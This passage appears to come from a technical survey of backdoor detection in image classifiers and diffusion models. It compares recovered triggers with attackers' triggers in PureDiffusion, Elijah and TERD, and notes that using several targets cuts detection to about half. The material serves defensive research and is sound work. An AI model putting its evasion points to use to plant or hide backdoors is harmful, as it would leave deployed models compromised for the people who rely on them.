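A recovered trigger can work without matching the attacker's exactly. In one of the 2024 PureDiffusion tests, the attacker's trigger, a warning sign, produced the target image, a cat, in 62.5% of trials, while the recovered pattern produced it every time. The distance between the two patterns was 31.7, not much less than the 39.7 for a pattern recovered by Elijah that never worked. Training had made the network respond to a range of patterns, and the search found one that worked better than the attacker's.

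In *Forging the Unforgeable*, Li and colleagues call two triggers behaviourally equivalent if a model is equally likely to output the target class for either of them on any input. They prove that a test based only on the model's responses cannot distinguish such triggers. This is a problem for a dataset owner who wants to show that a particular trigger is theirs, but not for a defender, who only needs to know that some trigger works.

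Popovic and colleagues argue that any trigger with a high ASR is a vulnerability, whether or not anyone planted it. Finding such a trigger is reason enough not to use a model in a safety-critical system, but it does not prove that someone attacked the model, because a pattern such as Liao and colleagues' strongest road-sign trigger can also fool a clean classifier.

With a diffusion model, a working trigger is better evidence of an attack, because a clean model rarely generates the same picture from different noise. PureDiffusion generates several pictures with the recovered trigger and several without it, and flags the model if those without it differ from one another at least five times as much as those with it. An attacker can weaken this test by using several targets. With three targets, the test detected only 52.46% of backdoored models, although the check on the trigger itself detected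 97.11%.

Recovering the exact trigger matters more if the defender wants to keep using the model. TERD can also filter incoming noise by checking whether it fits a Gaussian centred on the recovered trigger better than one centred on zero. If the recovered trigger has little in common with the attacker's, the filter will let the attacker's noise through. For the same reason, retraining the model to ignore the recovered trigger could leave the attacker's trigger working.
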